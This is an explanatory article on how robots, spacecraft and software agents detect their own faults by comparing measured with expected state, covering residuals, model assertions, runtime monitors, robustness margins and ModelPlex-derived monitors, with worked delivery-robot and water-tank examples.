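# How autonomous and AI systems detect their own failures by comparing actual with expected state

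## What a system compares when it checks itself for failure

A machine or computer program can detect its own failures while it is running by comparing its observed condition with what it should have observed and treating a large enough difference as a sign of trouble. Nyberg and Frisk (2019), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, describe one such check as common in production cars. A sensor measures the flow of air into the engine, and the engine computer also calculates that flow from the inlet manifold pressure and the engine speed, which are measured by two other sensors. If the measured and calculated flows differ significantly, either one of the three sensors is giving a false reading or there is a leak somewhere between the flow sensor and the cylinder.

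Spacecraft, delivery robots and software agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other programs) can all detect their own failures by comparing actual with expected state. They differ mostly in the source of the expectation, which may be a written rule, an equation, a running simulation, a model learned from data, or the result an action should have had.

### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect or disturbance inside a system, such as a worn motor, that may lead to a failure. A failure means that the system no longer does what it must, such as when a parcel never arrives. A system can have a fault for months without failing, and a check that detects only failures will raise no alarm during that time.

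Engineers define "fault" and "failure" in different ways. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of a system property from its acceptable or usual condition, and reserves "failure" for a permanent loss of a required function. An intermittent irregularity is only a "malfunction". The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 is less strict about permanence. As the OPC Foundation reproduces it, a fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove the ability to perform a required function. The OPC Foundation's companion entry for "failure" includes operation in any way other than as required. By that definition, a robot that stalls at a crossing for ten seconds has failed, even if it then drives on. This definition fits self-checking systems best because many of their failures are temporary.

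Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, reverses the order and defines a failure as an event that results in a fault. Its entry for *fault* (2015) describes an inability to perform as required, due to an internal state. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) uses "fault" more broadly and counts external disturbances and stealthy manipulation by an adversary among its causes. Readers therefore have to check which convention an author follows.

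### Why the true state never enters the comparison

The state of a system is its condition at a given moment. For a robot that means position, speed, battery charge and so on; for a software agent it means which files exist, which processes are running and what a database contains. Three versions of the state matter for self-checking:

- The desired state is the condition that the system should reach or maintain.
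- The predicted state is the condition that should follow, according to a model, from the last state and the actions taken since.
- The estimated state is the system's own reckoning of its actual condition, which it makes from sensors or, in software, from queries.

The true state is missing from this list because no system has access to it. In the standard set-up that Sheikhi and colleagues describe, the component that looks for faults receives only two signals, the control inputs and the measured outputs. The internal state, the noise, the disturbances and the fault itself are all unknown. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing hardware in orbit, puts the same thing in a formula. Each computing node has a hidden state of health $x_k$ at time step $k$, receives commands and workload $u_k$, and sends back telemetry $y_k$.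 The quantity to watch is

$$r_k = y_k - h(\hat{x}_k, u_k)$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ is the estimate of the hidden state and $h$ converts that estimate into the telemetry that it implies. The true $x_k$ does not appear. If the estimate is bad, $r_k$ can be large in a healthy node or small in a sick one, and the paper accordingly warns against resting a critical function on a single sensor whose own breakdown would look the same as the failure it monitors.

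Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, recounts two aviation incidents, one caused by a wrong estimate of the aircraft's state and the other by a wrong expectation. Near Perth in 2005, the unit that supplies a Boeing 777 with air and motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart algorithm assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, display software treated an indicated roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and performed a reset, which blanked the pilots' instruments. The roll rate was real, and the pilots were trying to recover from a major upset. A mismatch between observation and expectation therefore doesn't show which of the two to distrust.

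There must also be something to compare. Nyberg and Frisk show that a check is possible only where the available observations allow at least two different ways of determining the same quantity. A second sensor gives one such way, and a model can take its place, an arrangement that engineers call analytical redundancy. Suppose that a robot's speed $y$ is always some fixed but unknown multiple $\theta$ of its motor command $u$, so that $y = \theta u$. One pair of readings reveals nothing, because some value of $\theta$ will always fit. With readings at two times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the unknown multiple drops out:

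$$y(t_2)\,u(t_1) - y(t_1)\,u(t_2) = 0$$

A nonzero result means the relation between command and speed has changed. A motor that was weak from the start would pass this test because its multiple, though too low, stays constant. To detect that weakness, the system needs a better model, one that includes the correct value of $\theta$ in advance.

### The desired state and the predicted state

For example, a delivery robot might have a command to drive at 1.0 metre per second and check itself ten times a second. A healthy robot would travel ten centimetres between checks, but this one has a faulty motor that delivers only 90% of any commanded speed.

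The robot can compare its estimated state with the desired state to check whether it is meeting its goal or obeying its rule. It can also compare its estimated state with the predicted state to check whether its last action had the effect that the model implies. With nothing else on board, both comparisons reveal the weak motor. The robot moves at 0.9 metres per second, but its desired speed is 1.0, and a healthy motor given a command of 1.0 would have produced 1.0.

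Most robots, however, have a speed controller, a feedback loop that measures the speed of the wheels and adjusts the motor command until the measurement matches the target. If the robot is slow, the controller raises the command until the wheels turn at the right speed. From then on the robot drives at 1.0 metre per second and the parcel arrives on time, so comparing the actual speed with the desired speed shows no error, even though the motor is still as faulty as before.

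The fault now shows in the command, because the controller has to request more than 1.0 metre per second to reach that speed. Given this higher command, a model of a healthy motor predicts a faster speed than the robot reaches. The gap between the two speeds lasts as long as the fault does, and an equation model can quantify it.

| Situation | Does the robot drive at 1.0 m/s? | Does the motor respond as a healthy one would? |
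|---|---|---|
| Healthy motor | Yes | Yes |
| Weak motor, no speed controller | No | No |
| Weak motor, speed controller compensates | Yes | No |
| Healthy motor, planning software wrongly commands 0.8 m/s | No | Yes |

The last row shows the opposite case. Every action has exactly its predicted effect, but the robot is still late because it chose the wrong actions. A system that compares the actual state only with its own predictions will never detect this kind of mistake.

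Nyberg and Frisk call a controller passively fault tolerant if it performs satisfactorily despite faults of limited size. This tolerance is useful, but it can hide a fault from the speed check. The controller can compensate only while the motor has power to spare. On a steep ramp with a full load, the command may reach its upper limit, and the speed then drops with no earlier warning from the check. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* lists detecting faults inside closed control loops, and detecting small faults early, among the requirements that call for advanced methods.

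A third incident in Rushby's paper illustrates the same two comparisons. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer was generating correct commands for the fuel pumps but could no longer put them on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. Rushby proposes monitoring a rule, such as that the pumps should activate at least once per hour or that the feeding tanks should never fall below a minimum level. Either rule compares the actual state with a desired one. Comparing the tank levels with the levels predicted from the commands could presumably have revealed the discrepancy earlier, well before any tank ran low.

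### Checking a model and running a model

In a built-in model check, a system tests whether its own behaviour fits an explicit rule or model. The term is easily confused with model checking, a proof technique that engineers use at design time. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, explains that model checking determines whether a property holds in every state of a formal specification. It therefore covers everything the system could do, but only as the specification describes it, whereas a built-in check covers only what actually happens as the real system runs in its real surroundings.

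Design-time verification and runtime monitoring can work together. A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system in operation and reports when a condition no longer holds. In one project that Luckcuck describes, engineers used a model checker to verify that an autonomous vehicle, as specified, always keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. The proof depends on the model's assumptions about traffic, so a monitor checks whether the surroundings still match the model while the car is on the road. If another vehicle comes closer than the model allows, the car enters a safe stop mode. Luckcuck calls the difference between a design-time model and the world the "reality gap".

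Simulation-based deviation detection runs a model forward and compares its output with what the real system does. A simulation gives a specific expected value, so the system can measure how far off it is, whereas a rule usually divides behaviour into allowed and forbidden. Nyberg and Frisk simulate a simple process in which a fault in the actuator (the part that carries out commands) begins at 7 seconds, grows until 12 seconds and then vanishes. The faulty run is hard to tell from the healthy one in a plot of the input and output. They then feed the same input to a model of the healthy process, subtract the model's output from the measured output, and smooth the result with a filter. The result stays at zero in the healthy run and departs from zero when the fault occurs, because the fault affects the process but not the model. The example demonstrates the principle but is little guide to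 performance on real machines, where the model is never perfect and there is always noise.

### The loop from observation to response

Whatever the source of the expectation, the check runs as a loop, and the delivery robot goes through it ten times a second.

The robot first reads its wheel sensors, notes the last command it sent to the motor, and estimates its speed. It then finds its expected speed, either by looking up the speed it should have or by calculating the speed a healthy motor would have produced, and subtracts one speed from the other. The difference between a measurement and the value a model predicted for it is called a residual.

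The difference is almost never zero, even in a robot that is working properly, because wheels slip and sensors are noisy. The system therefore needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Nyberg and Frisk treat this decision as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that there is no fault and that there is one. An alarm when there is no fault is a false alarm, and the time between the start of a fault and the alarm is the detection delay.

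Last, the system responds. It may log the event, alert a person, or switch to a simpler fallback behaviour, such as stopping. In IFAC's vocabulary, monitoring recognises and indicates anomalies, while supervision also acts to keep the system operating. After the alarm, many systems diagnose which part is faulty and how badly before they respond. Rushby points out that the diagnosis only needs to be detailed enough to choose among the available responses. For a jet engine there are four: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher.

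*Automatic Recovery from Software Failure*, a 2006 article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a system detected two failures and responded to each differently. Two rovers searched an imitation Martian landscape for scientific targets, and the researchers had placed a large rock where it would block one rover's view. When that rover's cameras detected the rock, the system made a new plan in which the other rover viewed the site from elsewhere, because the cause lay outside the software. The second rover's vision program then failed in the rock's deep shadow. The fault this time was in the program rather than the plan, so the system switched to a vision program that copes with low light, and the rovers finished the search. The test was a single staged scenario, and the article gives no rates of detection or false alarm.

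### Where the methods come from

Engineers long relied on fixed limits for each sensor and on duplicate hardware. Research on model-based alternatives began in the early 1970s, with chemical plants and aerospace among the first applications. In a NASA-funded doctoral thesis at MIT, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (1971), Beard designed "detection filters" whose error signals indicate where a failure has occurred, so that the system can restructure its control loop around the broken part. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covers failure-sensitive filters and statistical tests on the differences between measurements and a filter's predictions.

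Beard assumed that the computer doing all this was completely reliable, an assumption that later work dropped. Artificial intelligence researchers had separately developed a form of diagnosis that uses conflicts between expected and observed behaviour to identify the components that could explain them. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) still presents this and the control-engineering approach as the field's two main traditions. In May 1999, according to *Communications of the ACM*'s article on the rovers, the spacecraft Deep Space 1 ran autonomously for a week, during which it detected and diagnosed deliberately introduced faults and reconfigured its redundant hardware to resolve them. *Automatic Recovery from Software Failure* extends that approach to software. Programmers supply models of what a program is for and how it runs when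 healthy, which correspond closely to the desired and the predicted state. According to the article, the drawbacks are that someone has to write the models and keep them up to date, and that a mistake in them can hide a fault or cause a working component to be diagnosed as faulty.

Runtime verification grew out of formal methods, which use mathematics to reason about programs. Its tools generate monitors automatically from precisely stated properties. The idea of monitoring a critical property is older, and Rushby traces it to the "reference monitor" that computer-security researchers introduced in 1972. He also sees reason to monitor software that has passed every test, because he expects it to fail mainly when an assumption its makers relied on to build and certify it doesn't hold in the world.

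For its 2027 symposium on fault detection, IFAC (2026) lists methods that use deep learning and large language models alongside model-based and statistical methods.

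## Built-in checks against rules and verified models

The simplest built-in check is an assertion, a line of code that tests whether a condition is true and reports an error if it isn't. For example, an assertion can confirm that a list isn't empty before the program reads its first item. Programmers have written assertions since the 1940s. More elaborate checks track a condition over time, and the strongest ones check whether the whole system still behaves like a model that engineers have proved safe. Stronger checks take more work to prepare, but passing them is better evidence that the system is working correctly.

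### Assertions on inputs and outputs

Assertions are harder to write for a machine-learning model, because nobody can specify the correct output for every image it might receive. But people can often recognise outputs that must be wrong. Stanford DAWN's 2019 blog post *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* describes running an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds, on footage from a security camera at an intersection in Wyoming. The box around a car would vanish for a moment and then come back. Some of the detector's output had to be wrong, because real cars don't disappear and reappear like that.

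The check for flickering takes about a dozen lines of code. For each car in the current frame, it searches roughly the previous ten frames for a similar box. If the car is missing from one frame but present in an earlier one, the check reports an error. It needs no access to the detector's internals and no independent knowledge of where the car is. The neighbouring frames provide a second way to determine whether a car is there, and Nyberg and Frisk say every check needs this kind of redundancy.

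*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) defines a model assertion as any function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, where zero means it flagged nothing. The score can be a yes or no, or a count, such as the number of objects that flickered. One example compares a camera with a LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The function counts the objects detected by the LIDAR's model that have no overlapping box in the camera's image. If the count is above zero, at least one of the two models is wrong, but the count doesn't show which. Another example uses heart recordings, for which European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. A model that switches rapidly between diagnoses is therefore probably making mistakes.

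The assertions that Kang and colleagues evaluated took at most 60 lines of code each, and between 88% and 100% of their alarms identified real errors. The model had been highly confident in many of those errors, so a monitor that relied on the model's own confidence would have missed them. These percentages don't measure how many errors the assertions missed. For example, an assertion that checks for flickering, where an object disappears and reappears between frames, can't catch a car that the detector misses in every frame.

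When an assertion fails, the system can record the failure or act on it. Stanford DAWN suggests returning control to a human operator, or having people label the affected frames correctly so that engineers can retrain the detector.

### Rules about sequences of events

Many requirements concern order and timing, such as how soon a robot must stop after a command. In runtime verification, an engineer writes such a requirement in a formal language, and a compiler turns it into a monitor. While the system runs, the monitor receives a stream of timestamped events, such as sensor readings and commands, checks them against the requirement, and outputs a verdict.

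The verdict on a rule may stay open for some time. If a robot must stop within two seconds of a command, the verdict is open until the robot stops, which satisfies the rule, or two seconds pass, which violates it. If the rule is that the robot must always keep its distance from people, the only final verdict possible while the robot is running is a violation, because it could still break the rule later.

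*Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) describes a monitoring language called RTLola, with examples from aircraft. Some rules check a single sensor, for instance that the altitude is not negative or that the barometer delivers between 9 and 11 readings per second. Others compare sensors, for instance by raising an alarm if two speed readings differ by more than a threshold three times in a row. A mission-level rule can compare the distance flown between two waypoints with the straight-line distance, warn of any large detour, and report an error after more than ten. Such rules mostly assume that the sensor values are correct, so they depend on the lower-level rules to detect bad readings.

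A formal rule can also differ from what its writer meant, as Schwenger shows with the barometer. The monitor counts the readings once per second. If three readings arrive in the first half of one second and seven in the second half, and the next second has seven and then three, each count is ten and the monitor raises no alarm. But 14 readings arrived in the one-second span from the middle of the first second to the middle of the next.

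This gap exists because memory is limited. To enforce the limit over every possible one-second span, a monitor would have to store the arrival time of each reading from the past second, and any number of readings might arrive. RTLola accepts only rules whose memory use has a known limit, so that the monitor can't run out of memory in flight. Other languages can express the exact rule but lack that guarantee. To catch unintended rules, Schwenger suggests running them on recorded or simulated flights in which engineers have marked where they expect alarms. A discrepancy may reveal an error in the rule or show that two people understood the requirement differently.

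### Measuring how narrowly a rule holds

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that vary over time. It has an operator $G$, meaning "always", and an operator $F$, meaning "at some point", and either can carry a time window. Two rules for a delivery robot might be that it always stays more than 0.5 metres from any person, and that within 2 seconds of a stop command its speed is below 0.05 metres per second. With $d$ for the distance to the nearest person and $v$ for the speed, the rules are

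$$\varphi_1 = G\,(d > 0.5)$$

$$\varphi_2 = G\,(\text{stop} \rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,(v < 0.05))$$

These formulas give more than a yes or no. Their robustness value is the margin by which a rule holds, or, if negative, the margin by which it fails. At a single moment, the margin of the distance rule is $d - 0.5$ and that of the speed condition is $0.05 - v$. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule. "At some point" takes the largest margin in its window, because one good moment is enough. For a single stop command at time zero, this gives

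$$\rho_1 = \min_t\,\big(d(t) - 0.5\big), \qquad \rho_2 = \max_{0 \le t \le 2}\,\big(0.05 - v(t)\big)$$

Now suppose the robot is driving straight towards a person standing still. It receives a stop command when it is 1.8 metres away and moving at 1.0 metre per second. Good brakes slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second, and worn brakes by only 0.4.

| Time since stop command (s) | Speed, good brakes (m/s) | Distance, good brakes (m) | Speed, worn brakes (m/s) | Distance, worn brakes (m) |
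|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

With good brakes, the smallest distance is 0.80 metres, so $\rho_1 = 0.30$. The speed reaches zero just as the two seconds end, so $\rho_2 = 0.05$. Both rules hold. With worn brakes, the distance rule still holds, but $\rho_1$ falls to 0.05. The lowest speed in the two-second window is 0.20, so $\rho_2 = -0.15$ and the robot has broken the stop rule.

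A yes-or-no verdict on the distance rule would be the same in both runs, but the margin shows the drop from 30 centimetres to 5. The margin also shows how much measurement error the verdict can withstand. A margin of 5 centimetres is enough to establish that the rule held at the moments of measurement if the distance sensor is accurate to 3 centimetres, but not if it is accurate only to 10. Combining rules requires care because the first margin is in metres and the second in metres per second, so which is smaller can depend on the choice of units.

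Neither rule gives much warning. The stop rule gives a result two seconds after the command, and the distance rule detects a violation when the robot is already too close.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A program that violates a rule can often stop before it does any damage, but a moving machine's monitor must check a condition that fails early enough for the machine to avoid a collision. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for automatically deriving such conditions from a model that engineers have already proved safe.

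Their running example is a water tank. A controller measures the water level $x$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and sets the flow $f$ into or out of the tank. The level must stay between zero and a maximum $m$. In the model, the controller may choose any flow in the range

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon}$$

and the level then changes at the rate $f$ until the next measurement. The upper limit is the fastest inflow that can't overfill the tank even if it continues for the full $\varepsilon$ seconds.

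Mitsch and Platzer write the model, including both the controller's choices and the physics, in a notation called differential dynamic logic. If $\alpha$ stands for one cycle of control and flow, and $\alpha^*$ for any number of cycles, the safety claim is

$$0 \le x \le m \;\rightarrow\; [\alpha^*]\,(0 \le x \le m)$$

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". A theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs, establishes this claim before the system operates. The proof says nothing about the real tank unless the real tank behaves like the model. At runtime the question is therefore whether some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. With a plus sign marking the current values and $t$ the time since the controller last ran, the question becomes

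$$\langle \alpha^* \rangle\,(x = x^+ \wedge f = f^+ \wedge t = t^+)$$

where the angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run". This formula is already a perfect monitor in principle, but it contains a loop, free choices and a differential equation, which are too slow to work through in every control cycle. The theorem prover simplifies it in advance:

1. It replaces the loop by a single cycle, since the monitor will run once per cycle anyway.
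2. It replaces the controller's free choice of flow by the flow that the system actually used.
3. It replaces the differential equation by its solution, $x + ft$, and inserts the elapsed time.
4. It removes whatever it can prove to be always true. The conditions left over are the monitor.

For the water tank, the result is

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon} \;\wedge\; x^+ = x + f^+t^+ \;\wedge\; x \ge 0 \;\wedge\; x + f^+t^+ \ge 0 \;\wedge\; 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon$$

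The flow must have been one the model allows, the new level must equal the old level plus what flowed in, neither level may be negative, and the controller must have run on time. Checking these conditions takes only a little arithmetic on the latest readings.

For example, a tank might hold at most 10 litres and contain 9, with a controller that runs on a two-second cycle. The inflow can then be at most 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses that flow, the tank should contain exactly 10 litres two seconds later. A reading of 9.6 litres violates the monitor condition, and the cause could be a leak or a valve stuck half open. The tank is still within its limit, so a check of the safety condition alone would report nothing.

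Mitsch and Platzer explain that the safety condition is a poor thing to monitor because the tank has already overflowed by the time it fails. The proof's invariant, a condition that every cycle of the model preserves, is also a poor choice. Once it fails, the proof no longer covers what the controller does next, and in the tank example the invariant is the same as the safety condition. The derived monitor can fail while both conditions still hold, which leaves time to act.

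### What each ModelPlex monitor tests

The formula above is a model monitor. ModelPlex also derives two others, which run at different points in the control cycle.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it tests | What follows if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | At the start of a cycle, on fresh measurements | Whether the model could have moved from the previous state to this one | The fail-safe action starts |
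| Controller monitor | After the controller's decision, before it reaches the actuators | Whether the verified controller model allows this command in this state | A command already proved safe replaces it |
| Prediction monitor | Also before the command takes effect | Whether every state reachable before the next cycle is safe, even if the physics departs from the model by up to a fixed bound | The fail-safe controller takes over |

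The controller monitor stops unsafe commands before they reach the actuators, so the system can use an unverified controller, including one that relies on machine learning. Of the three monitors, only the model monitor compares what has physically happened with what the model implies. That comparison comes after the event, when the system may already be unsafe. The prediction monitor is meant to prevent this.

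Each monitor has its own theorem. The model monitor's theorem guarantees that the safety condition holds now if the system started in a state that satisfies the model's initial condition and the monitor has passed in every cycle since. Each pass shows that the latest step was possible in the model, so the steps together form a possible run, and the earlier proof covers every possible run. The controller theorem guarantees that a command that passes preserves the invariant, provided that the invariant already held, and leaves a state from which the modelled physics can continue. The prediction theorem guarantees that the invariant will hold throughout the next cycle as long as the physics stays within the assumed bound. Without such a bound there can be no guarantee, because the system could reach any state between two measurements.

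Mitsch and Platzer tested the first two monitors in a simulated tank. The controller ran every two seconds, and they programmed it to command too much inflow. At 4 seconds the controller monitor rejected the command, and the fail-safe action drained the tank. At 12 seconds the researchers added an unexpected inflow of 0.05 litres per second. The controller monitor couldn't detect it because the commands were fine. The model monitor detected it at the next measurement, at 14 seconds, and the disturbance was small enough that the fail-safe action still kept the level below the maximum. The simulation shows which kind of problem each monitor detects, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed.

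The controller monitors for cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot were also small, at 78 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations each. For model monitors, the automatic tool handled only the water tank, because it did not yet support the more complicated physics of the other cases.

### When the system can't measure everything

The tank monitor requires the new level to equal the predicted level exactly. With real sensors and valves, this check would fail almost every cycle, so the model must include some tolerance. A follow-up paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), extends the method to systems with imperfect actuators and sensors, in which some relevant quantities cannot be observed directly.

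An actuator may not do exactly what it was told, for instance because a wheel slips. The system can't measure the slip but can measure its effect on speed, so the monitor tests whether any slip within the allowed range would explain the new speed. The monitor handles sensor error similarly. If a sensor is accurate to within $\Delta$, the true value lies within $\Delta$ of each reading. The monitor accepts two successive readings if, under the model, some possible true value for the first could lead to some possible true value for the second.

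This pairwise test misses slow drift. Consider another aircraft that flies at a constant speed, measured with an error of at most 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so the readings 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74 pass at every step, even though no constant speed could have produced all four. To detect drift, Mitsch and Platzer add a rolling estimate that carries forward the range of true values compatible with all readings so far:

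| Reading | True speed according to this reading alone | True speed according to all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | None |

At the fourth reading, no possible value remains, and the monitor raises an alarm. It only has to store the current range, not the whole history. Mitsch and Platzer note that methods based on robustness values also tolerate bounded disturbances but cannot detect this kind of gradual sensor drift.

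This tolerance can make the monitors less accurate and their formulas much larger. In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error added to the water tank simulation, about 7% of the healthy steps caused a false alarm, and about 6% of the steps without an alarm were faulty. For a robot that avoids obstacles, the monitor took 275 operations with imperfect actuators and 10,980 with imperfect sensors, although in the second case the software's attempt to simplify the formula timed out after two minutes.

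The guarantee also has two new conditions. The controller must choose commands that are safe for every true value compatible with the reading, not just the most likely one, and the sensors must be as accurate as their specification states. The accelerometers in the Boeing 777 near Perth would have violated the second condition, so some other check has to detect broken sensors before the proof applies.

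### A braking check with a wrong assumption

The delivery robot shows what happens when a number in the model is wrong. It drives towards a fixed obstacle at a speed $v$ of 1.0 metre per second and checks its distance every 0.1 seconds. Its model assumes that the brakes slow it by $b = 0.5$ metres per second every second. Before it drives on for another cycle, it needs enough room for that cycle and for braking afterwards:

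$$v\varepsilon + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 \text{ metres}$$

The check passes when the robot is 1.2 metres from the obstacle. The robot then drives another 10 centimetres. The next check fails because the distance no longer exceeds 1.1 metres, so the robot brakes. If the assumption is right, it stops 10 centimetres short of the obstacle.

But if the brakes are worn and deliver only 0.4 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 1.25 metres, and the check should have required 1.35. The robot starts to brake with 1.1 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 0.35 metres per second, even though the monitor evaluated its condition correctly every time. Nothing reveals the wrong braking figure until the robot brakes, because worn brakes don't affect how it drives before then.

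A model monitor can detect the discrepancy only some time after braking starts. After 0.1 seconds the speed should be 0.95 metres per second but is 0.96. If the speed sensor has an error of up to 0.02, sensor error alone can make two readings differ by 0.04, so the pairwise test has to allow that much. The weak brakes add a discrepancy of only 0.01 per cycle, so the test would pass in most cycles and raise an alarm only if the errors in two successive readings were near opposite extremes. If every reading were exact, a rolling estimate would detect the discrepancy after about half a second. By then the robot is 0.65 metres from the obstacle and needs 0.80 metres to stop. It is already braking, which is the usual fail-safe action, so the alarm helps only if the robot can also steer or has a second brake.

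Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) verify robot controllers in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They use symbols in place of numbers, so their proofs hold for any value of the braking power. Someone still has to supply the value for a particular robot, and they point out that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic.

A prediction monitor would prevent the collision, but only with a wide enough bound. If it allows for brakes as weak as 0.4, it requires 1.35 metres and the robot stops in time. If it allows for only 10% less than the assumed braking power, it requires about 1.21 metres. The robot then begins to brake at 1.2 metres and still hits the obstacle, at 0.2 metres per second. A wider bound makes the robot keep further away from everything, even when its brakes are fine. Braking firmly now and then where there is nothing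 to hit would also help, because it would give the model monitor the data to reveal the weak brakes before they mattered. Mitsch and Platzer regard frequent violations as a sign that engineers should revise the model.

### Missing rules, wrong rules and readable verdicts

All these checks cover only what someone thought to write down. Kang and colleagues collected many of their assertions by asking developers and researchers about errors they had already noticed, which is a good way to find recurring errors but not new ones. Even a rule for a known error can leave gaps. Their example function for LIDAR and camera counts objects that only the LIDAR detects, so its score stays at zero when only the camera detects an object or when both miss it.

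A proved rule can be incomplete too. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues distinguish several meanings of safety for a robot among moving obstacles. "Passive safety" requires the robot to be stationary whenever a collision occurs. A robot can meet this requirement even if it stops directly in front of a vehicle that has no room to brake, and a monitor derived from this definition would report no problem. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough space to avoid it.

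A wrong rule can miss events it should report, as the barometer rule does with some bursts, or reject correct data, as the display software on American Airlines Flight 903 did with a real roll rate. Deriving rules formally prevents some of these mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer describe an easy mistake to make when writing the tank monitor by hand. The model sets its clock to zero in each cycle, so one might require the measured time to be zero, even though the clock has been running since. Using the theorem prover avoids this kind of error, but the prover can't detect that the model describes the wrong tank.

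A robot can't directly measure some quantities, such as the friction of the floor ahead or where a pedestrian is about to walk, so a rule about either has to rely on an assumed range or an estimate. The rule about keeping 0.5 metres from people depends on detecting them, so the check can pass because of a perception error while someone is standing in the way. Software agents have fewer quantities they can't measure directly, since they can often query the result of an action and compare it with a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action succeeded.

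A monitor's verdict is easy to interpret. A failed condition shows which requirement the system broke, when and, with a robustness value, by how much. An engineer can read the rule and disagree with it, and the system can use the details of the failure to choose a fallback. Schwenger notes that the monitor's output is also useful after a mission, because it keeps safety-related data that ordinary logs may omit to save space.

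Unlike the other checks, ModelPlex provides a proof that a run is safe if the monitor has passed every time. The proof holds if the sensors meet their specification, the model covers the starting state, and the monitor's program correctly implements the formula. Safety during the next cycle also depends on the assumed bound. A failed model monitor means only that the proof no longer applies to the current run. The system may still be safe, like the tank that held 9.6 litres instead of 10.

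## Comparing measurements with the prediction of an equation model

A ModelPlex monitor gives a yes-or-no result for each step. An equation that predicts the next measurement gives more information, because the difference between the prediction and the measurement has a size and a sign. An engineer can often use these to work out how bad a fault is, and sometimes which part has it.

### A model in place of a second sensor

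The traditional way to check a sensor is to install several copies and take a vote among their readings. *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Chen, 1995) gives the electronic flight controls of the Airbus A320 as an example. The copies cost money to buy and maintain, and they take up space. Analytical redundancy replaces the copies with a model. The model's equations run as software on the computer that already controls the machine, so they add no hardware that could break, and they often need no extra sensors.

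A fixed limit on each signal takes even less computation, but it causes false alarms when normal values change with the task. Chen adds that a single fault can push many signals past their limits at once, which makes the fault's source hard to find.

For the delivery robot, one equation is enough. If $v_k$ is the speed at check $k$ and $u_k$ is the command, a healthy robot follows

$$v_{k+1} = 0.8\,v_k + 0.2\,u_k$$

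With a constant command, each tenth of a second closes a fifth of the gap between the speed and the command, so the robot settles at the commanded speed. This is a small example of a state-space model, which describes how a system's internal state changes and how that state affects the measurements. A simplified version of the general form that Sheikhi and colleagues use is

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + B_d d_k + B_f f_k + w_k$$

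$$y_k = C x_k + D_f f_k + e_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the commands and $y_k$ the measurements. The disturbance $d_k$ might be wind or a hill, $w_k$ and $e_k$ are random noise, and $f_k$ is the fault. The matrices describe how strongly each signal affects the others. For the robot, whose only state is its speed, $A = 0.8$ and $B = 0.2$. It measures its speed directly, so $C = 1$.

### The weak motor in a single step

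A motor that delivers 90% of any command changes the robot's equation to $v_{k+1} = 0.8\,v_k + 0.2 \times 0.9\,u_k$. The check still uses the healthy equation and starts each prediction from the latest measured speed, so the residual is

$$r_{k+1} = y_{k+1} - (0.8\,y_k + 0.2\,u_k)$$

Once the speed has settled, and if the sensor is exact, the results are:

| Situation | Command | Measured speed (m/s) | Predicted speed (m/s) | Residual (m/s) |
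|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy motor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Motor at 90%, fixed command | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Motor at 90%, controller compensates | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.022 | −0.022 |

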